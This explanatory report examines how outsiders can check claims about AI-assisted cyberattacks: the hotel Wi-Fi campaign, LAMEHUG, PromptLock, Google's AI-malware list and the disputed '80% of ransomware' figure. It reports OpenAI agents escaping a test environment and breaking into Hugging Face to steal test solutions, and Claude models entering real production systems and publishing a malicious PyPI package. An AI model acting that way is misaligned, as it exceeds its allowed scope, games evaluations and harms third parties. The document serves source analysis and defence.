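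Readers depend mainly on Microsoft for the claim that Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft cited technical similarities to Storm-2372, another group it places within Midnight Blizzard, along with similar email theft methods, use of messaging apps and victims. This reasoning builds on Microsoft's earlier attributions, so if it was wrong about Storm-2372, its case for Storm-2945 is weaker too. Anthropic described an operator who speaks Russian, uses the name "JackPoterz" and takes a strong interest in Ukrainian officials and drones. This points towards Russia, but it would fit the GRU about as well as the SVR. Anthropic published little evidence of its own on the one point where ReliaQuest and Microsoft leaned in different directions.

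The companies also differed on how the hackers got in. ReliaQuest suspected exposed administration pages and weak passwords, with low-to-medium confidence. Microsoft was still investigating in July, but it had noticed the same equipment and management systems recurring and suspected that the hackers had access to services that many venues shared. Anthropic then reported that the hackers had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and had used administrators' credentials to change the settings. That would explain the pattern Microsoft saw, but the match between these two kinds of evidence is less impressive because Microsoft had already been talking to Anthropic.

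ReliaQuest and Anthropic describe the victims differently for a simpler reason. ReliaQuest saw traffic from companies in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, and concluded that the hackers were targeting business travellers in general. Anthropic found that the hackers were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. A hijacked hotel network exposes every guest, and the hackers can decide afterwards whom to pursue. ReliaQuest presumably saw guests who worked for its customers, while Anthropic saw whom the operator was trying to find.

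### Later statements from governments and investigators

ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, warned about the hotel attacks in *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), published on 27 July, four days before Microsoft's report. The notice relays findings that it credits to "security researchers", and it gives the same starting month and the same three countries as ReliaQuest. The United States and Britain attributed Midnight Blizzard to the SVR before this campaign, so their attribution can't show that Midnight Blizzard attacked the hotels. Russia's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on Anthropic's report.

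Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network operator Lumen, may also have added substantial evidence. According to Cybernews' *Russian hackers found in hotel chain WiFis, targeting travelers* (2026), the lab reported that hackers had probably compromised three North American companies that manage Wi-Fi for seven of the ten largest American hotel chains, and it linked at least 70 victims' network addresses to the campaign. A network operator can see traffic that neither an AI provider nor a hotel guest's employer would see.

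Black Lotus Labs' count of three matches Anthropic's "at least three", but Black Lotus Labs may have known Anthropic's figure if it published later. Its timeline is more useful because it dates the waves of attacks through the three companies to June, 23 July and 24 July, dates Anthropic hadn't published. If Black Lotus Labs began its search with addresses from Microsoft's list, its traffic records would still be new evidence that the hackers had hijacked the networks, but not of who the hackers were.

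Cybernews also quotes updated research in which Microsoft wrote that "multiple hospitality managed service providers are implicated". In July, Microsoft had only suspected something similar. It may have confirmed this through its own investigation or learned it from ReliaQuest or Anthropic.

The Wi-Fi companies could settle part of the question by checking their records for the changes that Anthropic described and establishing when they happened and whose credentials the hackers used. Anthropic didn't name the companies, and Black Lotus Labs refers to them by number.

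## What can outsiders check without relying on the AI provider?

Anyone with a copy of a piece of malware can check whether it calls a language model, and a victim can usually confirm that somebody broke in. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out who the attackers were or how much of the operation the AI carried out. Most of the evidence about AI in the hotel Wi-Fi case came from Anthropic. In the main cases below, the first evidence came from a government response team, an antivirus company or the victim.

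The table rates what four kinds of evidence can establish for someone who can't see the provider's logs.

| Evidence | An intrusion happened | AI was used | How much the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sample | Weak, unless someone found it on a victim's machine | Strong if the program contacts a model | Strong for the program's own work, blind to everything else |
| Attacker's conversations with a model, recovered from his server or computer | Partial: the model may have exaggerated | Strong if the records are genuine | Strong for the recovered sessions |
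| Victim's disclosure | Strong | Rare | Weak |
| Published indicators | Good for anyone who finds a match | None | None |

### LAMEHUG: malware that asks a model for commands

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, identified deceptive emails to government bodies, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The emails seemed to come from a ministry official and carried a compressed file disguised as a ministry document. On 17 July, CERT-UA published *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), its report on the malware in that file.

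The spyware LAMEHUG contains plain-English requests for commands, whereas most spyware contains the commands themselves. It sends the requests from the victim's computer to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that Hugging Face hosts, and runs whatever commands come back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, prints two of the requests. One is for commands that create a folder and save details of the computer and its network there. The other is for commands that copy the user's Office, PDF and text files into the same folder. The malware then sends the folder's contents to the attackers.

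Analysts who have the file can read these requests themselves, so they don't need to trust CERT-UA or ask Hugging Face for its logs. Several have done so. Splunk, a security software company, published its own analysis, and Google found newer samples with better-disguised code and a different way of contacting the attackers' servers. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists copies disguised as AI image generators, a disguise that CERT-UA's English notice doesn't mention. The later analysts evidently had their own samples, so their work is much better corroboration than a news story would be.

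The sample also shows unusually clearly how much the AI did. The model wrote the commands for two simple tasks, and ordinary code did the rest. A programmer could easily have put the same commands in the malware beforehand. The two requests that Google printed are fixed and include no information about the victim's computer, so they give the model nothing to adapt to, although Splunk described LAMEHUG as adapting its behaviour in real time. The replies may vary between runs, which could make the malware harder to recognise, but that is a more modest capability than adapting to each victim's computer.

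The file can't show everything, even about the use of AI. The attackers might have used a chatbot to write LAMEHUG or the emails without leaving a trace. An analyst who runs the malware a year later may get different commands from the model, or no reply if someone has cancelled the access token. The analyst can confirm what the program requested, but not exactly what it ran on a particular victim's computer. Hugging Face might have been able to tell how often the malware was active, since the requests went through its service. Its account records would be less useful for identifying the attackers, who Google thinks were probably using stolen access tokens.

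The sample doesn't establish that the theft succeeded either. CERT-UA's English notice, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), describes the files the malware looks for and sends out, but doesn't mention any particular theft. Google made the stronger claim that the malware was "observed in operations", but didn't describe a loss. MITRE then wrote in the past tense that LAMEHUG "exfiltrated the collected files". That may well have happened, but MITRE seems to have turned a description of the program into a report of an event.

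### Who was behind LAMEHUG?

CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28, the Russian military intelligence group, with "moderate confidence". The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), noted that CERT-UA hadn't given its reasons. A sample of the malware does little to help outsiders check this attribution, because anyone who obtains the malware can use it or copy its methods.

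Four months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group stated without that qualification that APT28 had used the malware against Ukraine. It dated its identification to June 2025, before CERT-UA's report. If Google had recognised APT28 by then, its attribution was independent of CERT-UA's publication. But Google could also have seen the malware in June and attributed it to APT28 only after reading CERT-UA's report. Google's account of the malware gives no reasons for the attribution, so readers can't tell which happened.

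By April 2026, MITRE's entry stated that LAMEHUG "has been attributed to APT28" and listed APT28 as a user of the malware, without giving a confidence level. MITRE cites several sources and may have preferred Google's firmer wording. The antivirus company ESET had read Google's report but was more careful, writing in its threat report for the second half of 2025 that CERT-UA had made the attribution with medium confidence (ESET, 2025).

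### PromptLock: real code, but no criminals

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. ESET found the samples on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs and lets paying customers search the files.

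PromptLock sends prompts to a language model, which replies with small programs that search a computer, copy files and encrypt them. If a program fails, PromptLock sends the model the error log and asks for a corrected version. The model is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI therefore receives none of the prompts and couldn't have used its logs to confirm or deny anything.

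Outsiders could check PromptLock's code without OpenAI's help. ESET (2025) lists the file hashes of seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows, which other security companies could use to find the samples and read the instructions inside them. The evidence that PromptLock used AI was as good as the evidence for LAMEHUG. But nobody had found PromptLock on a victim's computer, and all ESET knew about the uploader was that they were in the United States.

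The uploader was a research team at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student on the team, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that they had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. They had built it to find out whether such an attack was feasible. ESET compared the prototype with its samples and reported that they matched, so the correction doesn't depend only on the university's account.

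The bitcoin address in the samples had been a strong hint that PromptLock was not a criminal's work. It belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, and a criminal would have little reason to have ransoms paid to someone else. ESET later cited the address as one of several signs that PromptLock was a proof of concept, a demonstration that something can be done.

ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept in its press release on the first day, and stated in an article that nobody had seen it in actual attacks. The idea that criminals were using it came mostly from the coverage. That same day, Witts (2025) reported in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had found the ransomware "in the wild". A malware analyst might use this phrase for any file found outside a laboratory, but most readers will take it to mean that attackers are using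 the file. Raz told CyberScoop that presenting PromptLock as "in the wild" had "really made coverage widespread".

ESET shares the blame with the press. Its announcement called the threat "very real", and the phrase "first known AI-powered ransomware" suggests that a crime has taken place, even if the next paragraph explains that none has.

### Did the corrections catch up?

The corrections came quickly but didn't last. The Hacker News (2025) updated its original article after ESET posted the news on X. ESET updated its own article on 3 September but maintained that its findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), another entry in the OECD's incident database, recorded that nobody had deployed PromptLock maliciously.

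Some corrections introduced a new error by exaggerating ESET's mistake. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* said ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware by malicious actors. Digital Watch's *Ransomware 3.0 raises alarm over AI-generated cyber threats* said ESET had mistaken them for live malware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* said ESET learned two days after its announcement that it hadn't found actual malware. The two news sites may have got this version from the university, in which case the three accounts are really one source. The university also had some reason to like a story in which its prototype fooled the experts.

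The original misunderstanding returned in December, when ESET published its report on the second half of 2025. Page 6 explains that academics had made the PromptLock prototype, but the foreword says that AI-powered malware "moved from theory to reality" with PromptLock's discovery and doesn't mention the academics. ESET's (2025) web summary consists mainly of the foreword, so someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn that PromptLock was an academic prototype.

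Digital Watch shows the effect on a single outlet. It first reported the discovery in *Researchers uncover first-ever AI-powered ransomware ‘Promptlock’* and then published a correction, its article about the laboratory prototype. Despite this correction, after ESET's December report it published *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, which begins by calling AI-driven malware "now an active threat, with ransomware like PromptLock" and says that AI-powered malware was attacking systems globally.

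Other publications made different errors. The headline of TechRadar's *AI-created ransomware and NFC attacks lead the surge in new cyberattacks* attributes part of a surge in attacks to PromptLock, although it had not been used in any attack. The article itself calls it a proof of concept. Aviatrix, a network security vendor, described a wave of AI-assisted ransomware attacks in early 2026 and gave PromptLock as a notable example.

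The correction and the later reports were separate documents, as with the notice that called one of the Iraqi informants a fabricator. The update was at the top of an August article, so readers who opened only a December report wouldn't see it. To inform them, ESET would have had to put the words "an NYU prototype" in the report's foreword.

Lists also made PromptLock look like part of a larger trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report lists five malware families with new AI features, including PromptLock, which it labels experimental. ESET's December report describes PromptLock and three of the others, citing Google for those three. Adding the two lists would give nine families, but there are only five. Google had observed three of the five in real operations, and one of these, FRUITSHELL, uses prompts only to confuse AI-based security tools.

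### When the malware leads back to a provider

Google is both a provider and a security firm, so it can sometimes examine both a piece of malware and the account behind it. In June 2025 it found PROMPTFLUX, malware that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's source code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. The code included a Gemini API key, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the activity.

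Anyone with a sample of the PROMPTFLUX malware could check much of what Google wrote about it. The malware's author had switched off the function that replaces the old code with the new, and had limited how often the program could contact Gemini. Google concluded that the malware was still in development or testing and couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer. Google didn't name a group, but noted that the file names resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use.

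PromptLock is a reason to be careful with that last inference. An unfinished program by an unknown author could also come from a student or a researcher, and a researcher who wants a realistic prototype would choose realistic file names. Google may have had better evidence from the account, such as payment details or other prompts, but it described none. Outsiders can check nearly everything about the code, but they depend on Google for evidence of the author's intentions.

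Victims seldom know whether an attacker used AI, but QUIETVAULT, another program on Google's list, leaves evidence of it with the victim. It steals programmers' access credentials, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. It puts what it finds in a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to ESET, attackers used it in a real campaign known as s1ngularity. A victim could find his stolen credentials in the repository, and if his AI tool keeps a session history, he could also find the attacker's prompts there.

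### Conversations recovered from attackers

Attackers who use a model as an agent often have a record of the work on their own machines. People outside the provider can read that record if the attackers leave a server unprotected or the police seize a computer. Unlike the provider's record, it may cover every model the attackers used. Such records might explain how researchers knew that one campaign had used both Claude Code and DeepSeek, though CERT-EU didn't give their method when it relayed the finding.

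Recovered conversations may be incomplete, and a rival or fraudster could have made them up. Often only the firm that found them can examine them, so readers depend on that firm's private archive instead of the AI provider's.

A provider can check whether recovered records are forged by looking for the same conversations in its own logs. Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that the records are genuine, which is odds of 4 to 1. The provider would almost certainly find a match if they are genuine, and perhaps 1% of the time if they are forged. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 100 and raises the analyst's confidence to about 99.75%.

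A match between the two records does not show whether the attack worked. If the model told its user that it had copied a tax database, both records will contain that statement whether or not it is true. An analyst who thought the statement 70% likely to be true before the provider's confirmation should still think so, apart from a small adjustment because the confirmation removed the risk of forgery. To find out whether the database was copied, the analyst needs the tax office's server logs or a sample of the data that its staff can recognise. A denial from the tax office is stronger evidence if it describes what the office searched, because the office might not have noticed a theft and would be embarrassed to admit one.

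If the provider says it found the conversations, that is a real check. It is weaker evidence if the provider says only that it closed some accounts after receiving a report, because a cautious company might do this before it had finished investigating.

### Hugging Face: the victim published first

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent framework had broken into its production systems. According to CERT-EU's summary, the attack exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing pipeline, stole credentials and spread between internal computer clusters. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but there was no evidence that it had tampered with the models and datasets Hugging Face offers the public. The company could investigate all of this on its own machines.

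OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face said that an AI agent was responsible, so Hugging Face's statement can't have come from OpenAI's finding. The dates come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August and which dates the attack to 11–13 July. The two companies' claims are more clearly independent than those about the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, where Microsoft and Anthropic were in touch before either published.

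The two companies also had separate records, Hugging Face of the attacked systems and OpenAI of its agents. OpenAI knew about the disclosure when it reached its conclusion, so it didn't discover the intrusion independently, but its search could have found nothing. It also had a strong reason not to blame itself. An AI company would rarely say its own agents carried out an attack if they hadn't, so the admission is much better evidence than an accusation against a foreign government would have been.

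CERT-EU's entry doesn't make this sequence clear. It begins with Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, then states in the next sentence that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment, without naming a source or a later date. A reader would probably conclude that Hugging Face had identified OpenAI's model on 16 July. The summary at the top of the same bulletin more accurately credits OpenAI with the finding.

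CERT-EU relays OpenAI's report that the models broke in to steal the solutions to a test. That motive would be hard to check from outside. Hugging Face's logs could confirm the times, the stolen credentials and the route through its network, and would show which files the agents opened, but not why they opened them.

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into three organisations' production systems during security tests run by another company. According to CERT-EU, the models mistook these systems for part of the test. They also briefly published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and it ran on 15 systems. The first public account came from Anthropic, the models' provider, but PyPI's operators and the owners of the 15 systems could have independent records of the package.

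### What published indicators add

Anthropic included a list of indicators in its September 2026 account of GTG-20006, the group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Organisations that Anthropic never contacted can use the list to check whether they were targets. Anthropic published no indicators for GTG-1002 in November 2025.

For this group, though, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic reported that the group's AI agents rebuilt any malware that security products recognised and put the new version on disposable servers. Any change to a file changes its hash, so a published hash can identify an old copy with near certainty but miss one built the next day. The list will be more useful to companies that keep records for several months than to those that check only current traffic.

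The same report describes a case, labeled GTG-50014, involving criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The report lists several aliases used by one operator and a web domain that imitates the French national police. Anthropic believes the domain served as branding for a shop selling stolen card details rather than as bait in emails, so a victim would probably not find it in its logs. Researchers who monitor criminal markets could check whether the shop existed and what it sold.

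People without access to the prompts could check other details of the case. Anthropic says that at a software company, one of the criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. The company and its customers may still have the access logs, which could confirm how many sets were taken and how long it took. The logs couldn't confirm Anthropic's claim that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

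Another attacker claimed that two companies he had also extorted paid him $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a service that pays people for reporting security flaws. HackerOne would have a record of such payments and possibly of who received them. Operators also claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic attributed this claim to the operators without vouching for it, and the energy company is best placed to check it.

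## How do analysts trace a claim to its origin and grade it?

Analysts trace a claim by finding out what each report's author relied on, then what that source relied on, until they reach someone who saw the evidence or can go no further. The main aid is a *source tree*, a diagram that links each report to the reports or data behind it. A full trace has eight steps:

1. Split the report into component claims, because each may have a different origin.
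2. List every source for each component claim. A source that supports one may have nothing on another.
3. Follow citations, acknowledgements and dates backwards. Open each cited document and find the passage. Acknowledgements can reveal contacts that the citations leave out, as Microsoft's thanks to Anthropic did in the hotel Wi-Fi case.
4. Look for distinctive figures, phrases and shared mistakes, which can reveal a link that nobody cited.
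5. Draw the source tree.
6. Merge the branches that end in the same observation, and count them once.
7. Ask what vantage point each remaining origin had, and whether someone there could have seen what the claim describes.
8. Record what you couldn't trace, so that the next reader doesn't take a gap for a check.

### Why a shared mistake is a better clue than a shared truth

Two sources that agree on a fact may both have checked it. If they share an odd mistake, one probably copied the other or both relied on the same source, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones.

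Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. Suppose two compilers each build a database of details about many attacks. A compiler who checks a detail independently gets it right 80% of the time, and each detail has ten equally likely wrong answers. If both compilers work independently, their databases will agree on the right answer for 64% of details and on the same wrong answer for only 0.4%. If the second compiler copies half the entries from the first database, these figures rise to 72% and 10.2%. A shared right answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of copying, while a shared mistake has one of about 25. An analyst would need 28 shared right answers to match the evidence from one shared mistake.

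A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is easy to make. Verizon's press release mentioned AI right beside its figure of 31%, so two reporters could have misread it in the same way without seeing each other's stories. Both stories would still have the press release as their origin.

### Tracing the claim that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI

The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI was on many websites in 2026. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported for SecureWorld that AI had powered 80.83% of 2,800 attacks. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, and TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* gave much the same figure. Rosenquist's post *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) also appeared on CISO Platform and the blogging site Steemit. Expedient, a technology vendor, credited the figure to "a recent MIT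 Sloan analysis" in *The AI Paradox* (2025).

These reports lead to one working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), which published the figure in April 2025. Researchers circulate working papers without waiting for peer review. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two at the security company Safe Security.

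The authors' own organisations were the first to repeat the figure. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan included it in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) and its *AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary*. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* made a stronger claim, that AI was "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations". MIT Sloan also promoted the paper in an article by Church, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*.

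Small details of wording show some of the routes the figure took. Siegel and colleagues wrote "fake customer support calls", which Church changed to "fake customer service calls". TechRadar has Church's version, in a sentence that matches his almost word for word, so its writer probably worked from the university's article. Mugglehead, a Canadian news site, printed "close to 30threat actors". The paper's PDF has a line break between "30" and "threat", so somebody evidently pasted the passage from the PDF and lost the space.

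Sivesind wrote that AI had powered "more than 2,272 attacks", but the paper's count was exactly 2,272. Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* contains the same error. One writer may have copied the other, or both may have used the same press material.

In the tree below, each item draws on the one it sits under.

- Attack counts for ten ransomware groups (source not stated), and eight footnotes cited as evidence that eight of the groups used AI
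  - Siegel and colleagues, April 2025
    - Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, newsletter and conference summary
    - Safe Security, web page
    - Church, original version, which survives in a blog's copy
      - TechRadar, probably
        - Çelebi, possibly
    - Sivesind
      - Red Sky Alliance, or a shared text behind both
    - Rosenquist, with two further copies
    - Mugglehead
    - Expedient, by an unknown route

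Every branch ends in the same paper, so a reader who has found a dozen pages has one source for the figure.

### What the 80% measured

The paper labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack, without checking the individual attacks for signs of AI. This gave 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%. Under this method, if a group had used a chatbot once to correct an email, all of its attacks would count as AI attacks.

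The total of 2,811 covers attacks by only ten groups, not all ransomware attacks. A table later in the paper gives yearly figures for these groups, and their 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. Play and Medusa, the two groups without the AI label, had 340 and 199 attacks, which accounts for the whole difference between the total and the AI-labelled count. The 80% is therefore the eight labelled groups' share of attacks by all ten. However, the table's heading calls all ten "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

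Siegel and colleagues also wrote that the ten groups accounted for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight labelled groups carried out about 65% of all ransomware attacks (80% of 80.83%), whether or not they used AI.

The footnotes offer little support for the labels. Gooding (2025) reported in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the advisories the report cites from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, mentions AI.

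| Groups | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV, BlackBasta | 1,707 | CISA advisories, none of which mentions AI |
| Akira | 314 | A web page whose title forecasts AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Cactus, DragonForce | 177 | One page about each group, both concerning a particular attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | A Check Point article on the group as "powered by AI" |

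For three quarters of the supposed AI attacks, the cited documents don't mention AI. FunkSec is the only group whose cited source has a title stating that the group already used AI, and it accounts for 74 of the 2,811 attacks (2.6%).

The paper gives no source for its attack counts. Its table lists 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, although the CISA advisory it cites dates the group's start to February 2024. One list in the paper also swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta. That mistake could help a future analyst trace copied figures, because anyone who credits ALPHV with 189 attacks in 2024 probably took the number from that list.

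The paper includes another case of circular reporting. Its table of groups that use AI begins with the five that Microsoft and OpenAI named in February 2024, and it cites Microsoft's post, so the table is not independent support for that disclosure.

### The criticism, and what happened to the figure

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He wrote that he monitored many of the groups and that they weren't using AI in the way the paper described. He also objected to the paper's classification of Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said he had laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported both reactions and the paper's removal. It said "several outlets" had cited the paper but didn't mention that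 TechRadar was one of them.

Much of this coverage also shared a source. TechRadar and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* both credited The Register, another technology site. TechRadar also quoted an answer from Google's AI search assistant that rejected the figure, though the answer may only have summarised the critics. This dependence on one source matters less here than it did for the doubts about Anthropic, because anyone with the paper can check the criticism by adding up the columns and opening the footnotes.

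MIT Sloan took the paper down in the autumn of 2025 and posted a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. References to the paper were removed from Church's article, and an editor's note was added, which was still there in May 2026.

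The correction didn't reach most of the copies. TechRadar's first article and the CISO Platform post were still available in March 2026, and the Steemit copy in June. So was Particle News' *AI Now Powers 80% of Ransomware, MIT Sloan–Safe Security Study Finds*, a summary that sets the figure beside unrelated findings from two other companies. Sivesind's and Mugglehead's articles were still online in July.

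Readers could mistake similar numbers in later surveys for confirmation of the MIT claim. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* takes its headline figure from an October 2026 survey by the security company Semperis. According to Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes*, the 84% combines two answers, that attackers used AI in 40% of attacks and that they exploited the victim's own AI systems in 44%. Only the 40% is comparable with the MIT claim. The corresponding figure for France was 1%, a gap so wide that respondents may have guessed or understood the question differently. The 65% in Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* is also based on victims' opinions, and victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI.

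Direct evidence from 2026 counts against the strongest version of the claim, that AI already ran most ransomware attacks in 2024. IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) quotes an IBM analyst who had studied an AI-written script from a ransomware attack and said the use of AI in malware development was "still in its early stages". ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* describes an attack on British schools in which a person apparently chose the goals and an AI agent carried out the steps. Bitdefender, the security firm that investigated the attack, called it the "first case of this kind", which it would be unlikely to do if such attacks had been routine in 2024.

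The weaker claim, that most ransomware criminals use AI for something, could still be true. Gooding quoted Beaumont and Steve Handy, who manages an incident response team, as saying they had never seen an AI ransomware attack, but incident responders normally can't tell whether AI wrote a phishing email.

### The Admiralty code and the grade "confirmed"

The most widely used grading scheme is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed and NATO later adopted. An analyst gives each item a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

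| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Analysts grade the source and the information separately because a reliable source can pass on a false story and an unreliable one can sometimes tell the truth. Under NATO's definitions, information should get a 1 only if the analyst is certain that it comes from a different source than the information already on file. If the analyst can't guarantee that the sources are independent, the highest grade available is 2.

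The label itself says only "confirmed by other sources", and a busy analyst may go no further. In September 2025 he could have graded SecureWorld's article B for a usually reliable publication, found the same percentage at TechRadar and on MIT Sloan's website, and recorded B1. Each of those is a different source in the everyday sense. After a trace, the grades look quite different:

| Component claim | Grade | Reason |
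|---|---|---|
| The eight groups carried out 2,272 attacks in 2024 | 3 | Plausible, but the counts have no stated source |
| They carried out 80% of all ransomware attacks | 5 | The total covers only ten groups |
| Criminals used AI somehow in 80% of attacks | 6 | The footnotes give almost no evidence either way |
| AI ran 80% of attacks largely by itself | 5 | Later investigators treated such attacks as new |

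Another analyst might reasonably grade some of these one step higher or lower. The letter is harder to assign. MIT's reputation suggests a B, but the letter depends on how reliable these authors were on this subject, and a reader who knew nothing else about them should probably have started with F.

Studies of the code suggest that people don't use it very consistently. Baker, McKendry and Mace examined ratings from American army exercises in 1968 and found that most were matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. The officers apparently let their opinion of the source determine the grade they gave the information. Mandel and colleagues (2023) gave combinations of grades to 25 professional intelligence analysts in one experiment and 27 in another, and asked how likely each item was to be accurate. When the letter and number didn't match, the analysts agreed less with one another and with their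 own earlier answers. A careful trace tends to produce mismatched grades, because it often finds a respectable publisher repeating a poorly supported claim. An analyst should therefore write a sentence of explanation beside the grade.

### Directives 203 and 206

American intelligence agencies rely more on written explanation. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 sets rules for citing sources. Both date from the reforms that followed the intelligence failures over Iraq.

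Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias, and to separate reported information from their own judgements. Directive 206 requires citations that let a reader find the original report, with short descriptions of the sources. It also provides for a *source summary statement*, a paragraph that describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and identifies which sources matter most to the conclusions.

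The summary statement is the natural place to disclose that sources depend on each other. Under these rules, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq would have had to cite its reports instead of just referring to "multiple sensitive sources", and readers could have seen how many came from Curveball. But the directives' list of factors affecting a source's quality doesn't include independence from the other sources, so an analyst could describe five reports accurately, one by one, without mentioning that they share an origin.

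### What STIX records

Security teams exchange much of their information as data for machines to process. The standard format is STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), which has several fields that can preserve a claim's origin:

- *created_by_ref* identifies whoever created the record, who may not have made the observation.
- *external_references* lists outside reports and web pages.
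- *confidence* is a number from 0 to 100 for how sure the creator is.
- A *sighting* is a separate record that somebody saw a threat or indicator. It can give the place, the dates, the number of times and a link to the raw data.

A sighting with raw data from a victim's own network comes closest to independent corroboration, at least for the claim that the indicator appeared there. But a sighting doesn't have to include raw data, and a platform can create one from someone else's report.

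In STIX, only the creator of a record may revise it. Another organisation that wants to change the record must make a new one, and should add a link called *derived-from* to the original. Without that link, a database will hold two records with different creators and no sign that they are connected.

The confidence field can make a bad grade look more precise. The standard's table for converting Admiralty grades changes "confirmed by other sources" to 90. If an analyst mistakes a repeated claim for independent confirmation, the next organisation's software receives a 90 and may never receive the analyst's reasons.

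### Can software find the copies?

Software can find many copies if it has enough material to compare. In 2009 the computer scientists Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava published a method for databases that contradict one another, and the earlier figures for shared mistakes follow their model. The difficulty is that the program needs to know which entries are mistakes to find the copiers, and needs to know the copiers to work out which entries are mistakes. It therefore goes round in a loop:

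1. Treat all the sources as independent and estimate which answers are true.
2. For each pair of sources, calculate the probability of copying, giving most weight to shared answers that look false.
3. Count the votes again, with less weight for probable copies.
4. Estimate how accurate each source is, and repeat until the results settle.

Suppose three databases date an attack to June and two date it to July, and the three also share two mistakes in other entries that the other two don't make. If the program starts with a 10% probability that any two of the three are linked by copying, the shared mistakes raise it to about 99%. Copiers in this example take half their entries from other sources, so the second vote for June counts for about 0.5 and the third for about 0.25. July then leads by 2 votes to about 1.8, although a simple vote would favour June.

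The authors tested the method on listings from online bookshops, which suit it because many shops describe the same books. It would also suit catalogues of attacks or lists of indicators. It would have been little help with the 80% claim, because each article offered only a few facts to compare. It also has trouble detecting careful copying from an accurate source, because the copy and the source share few mistakes.

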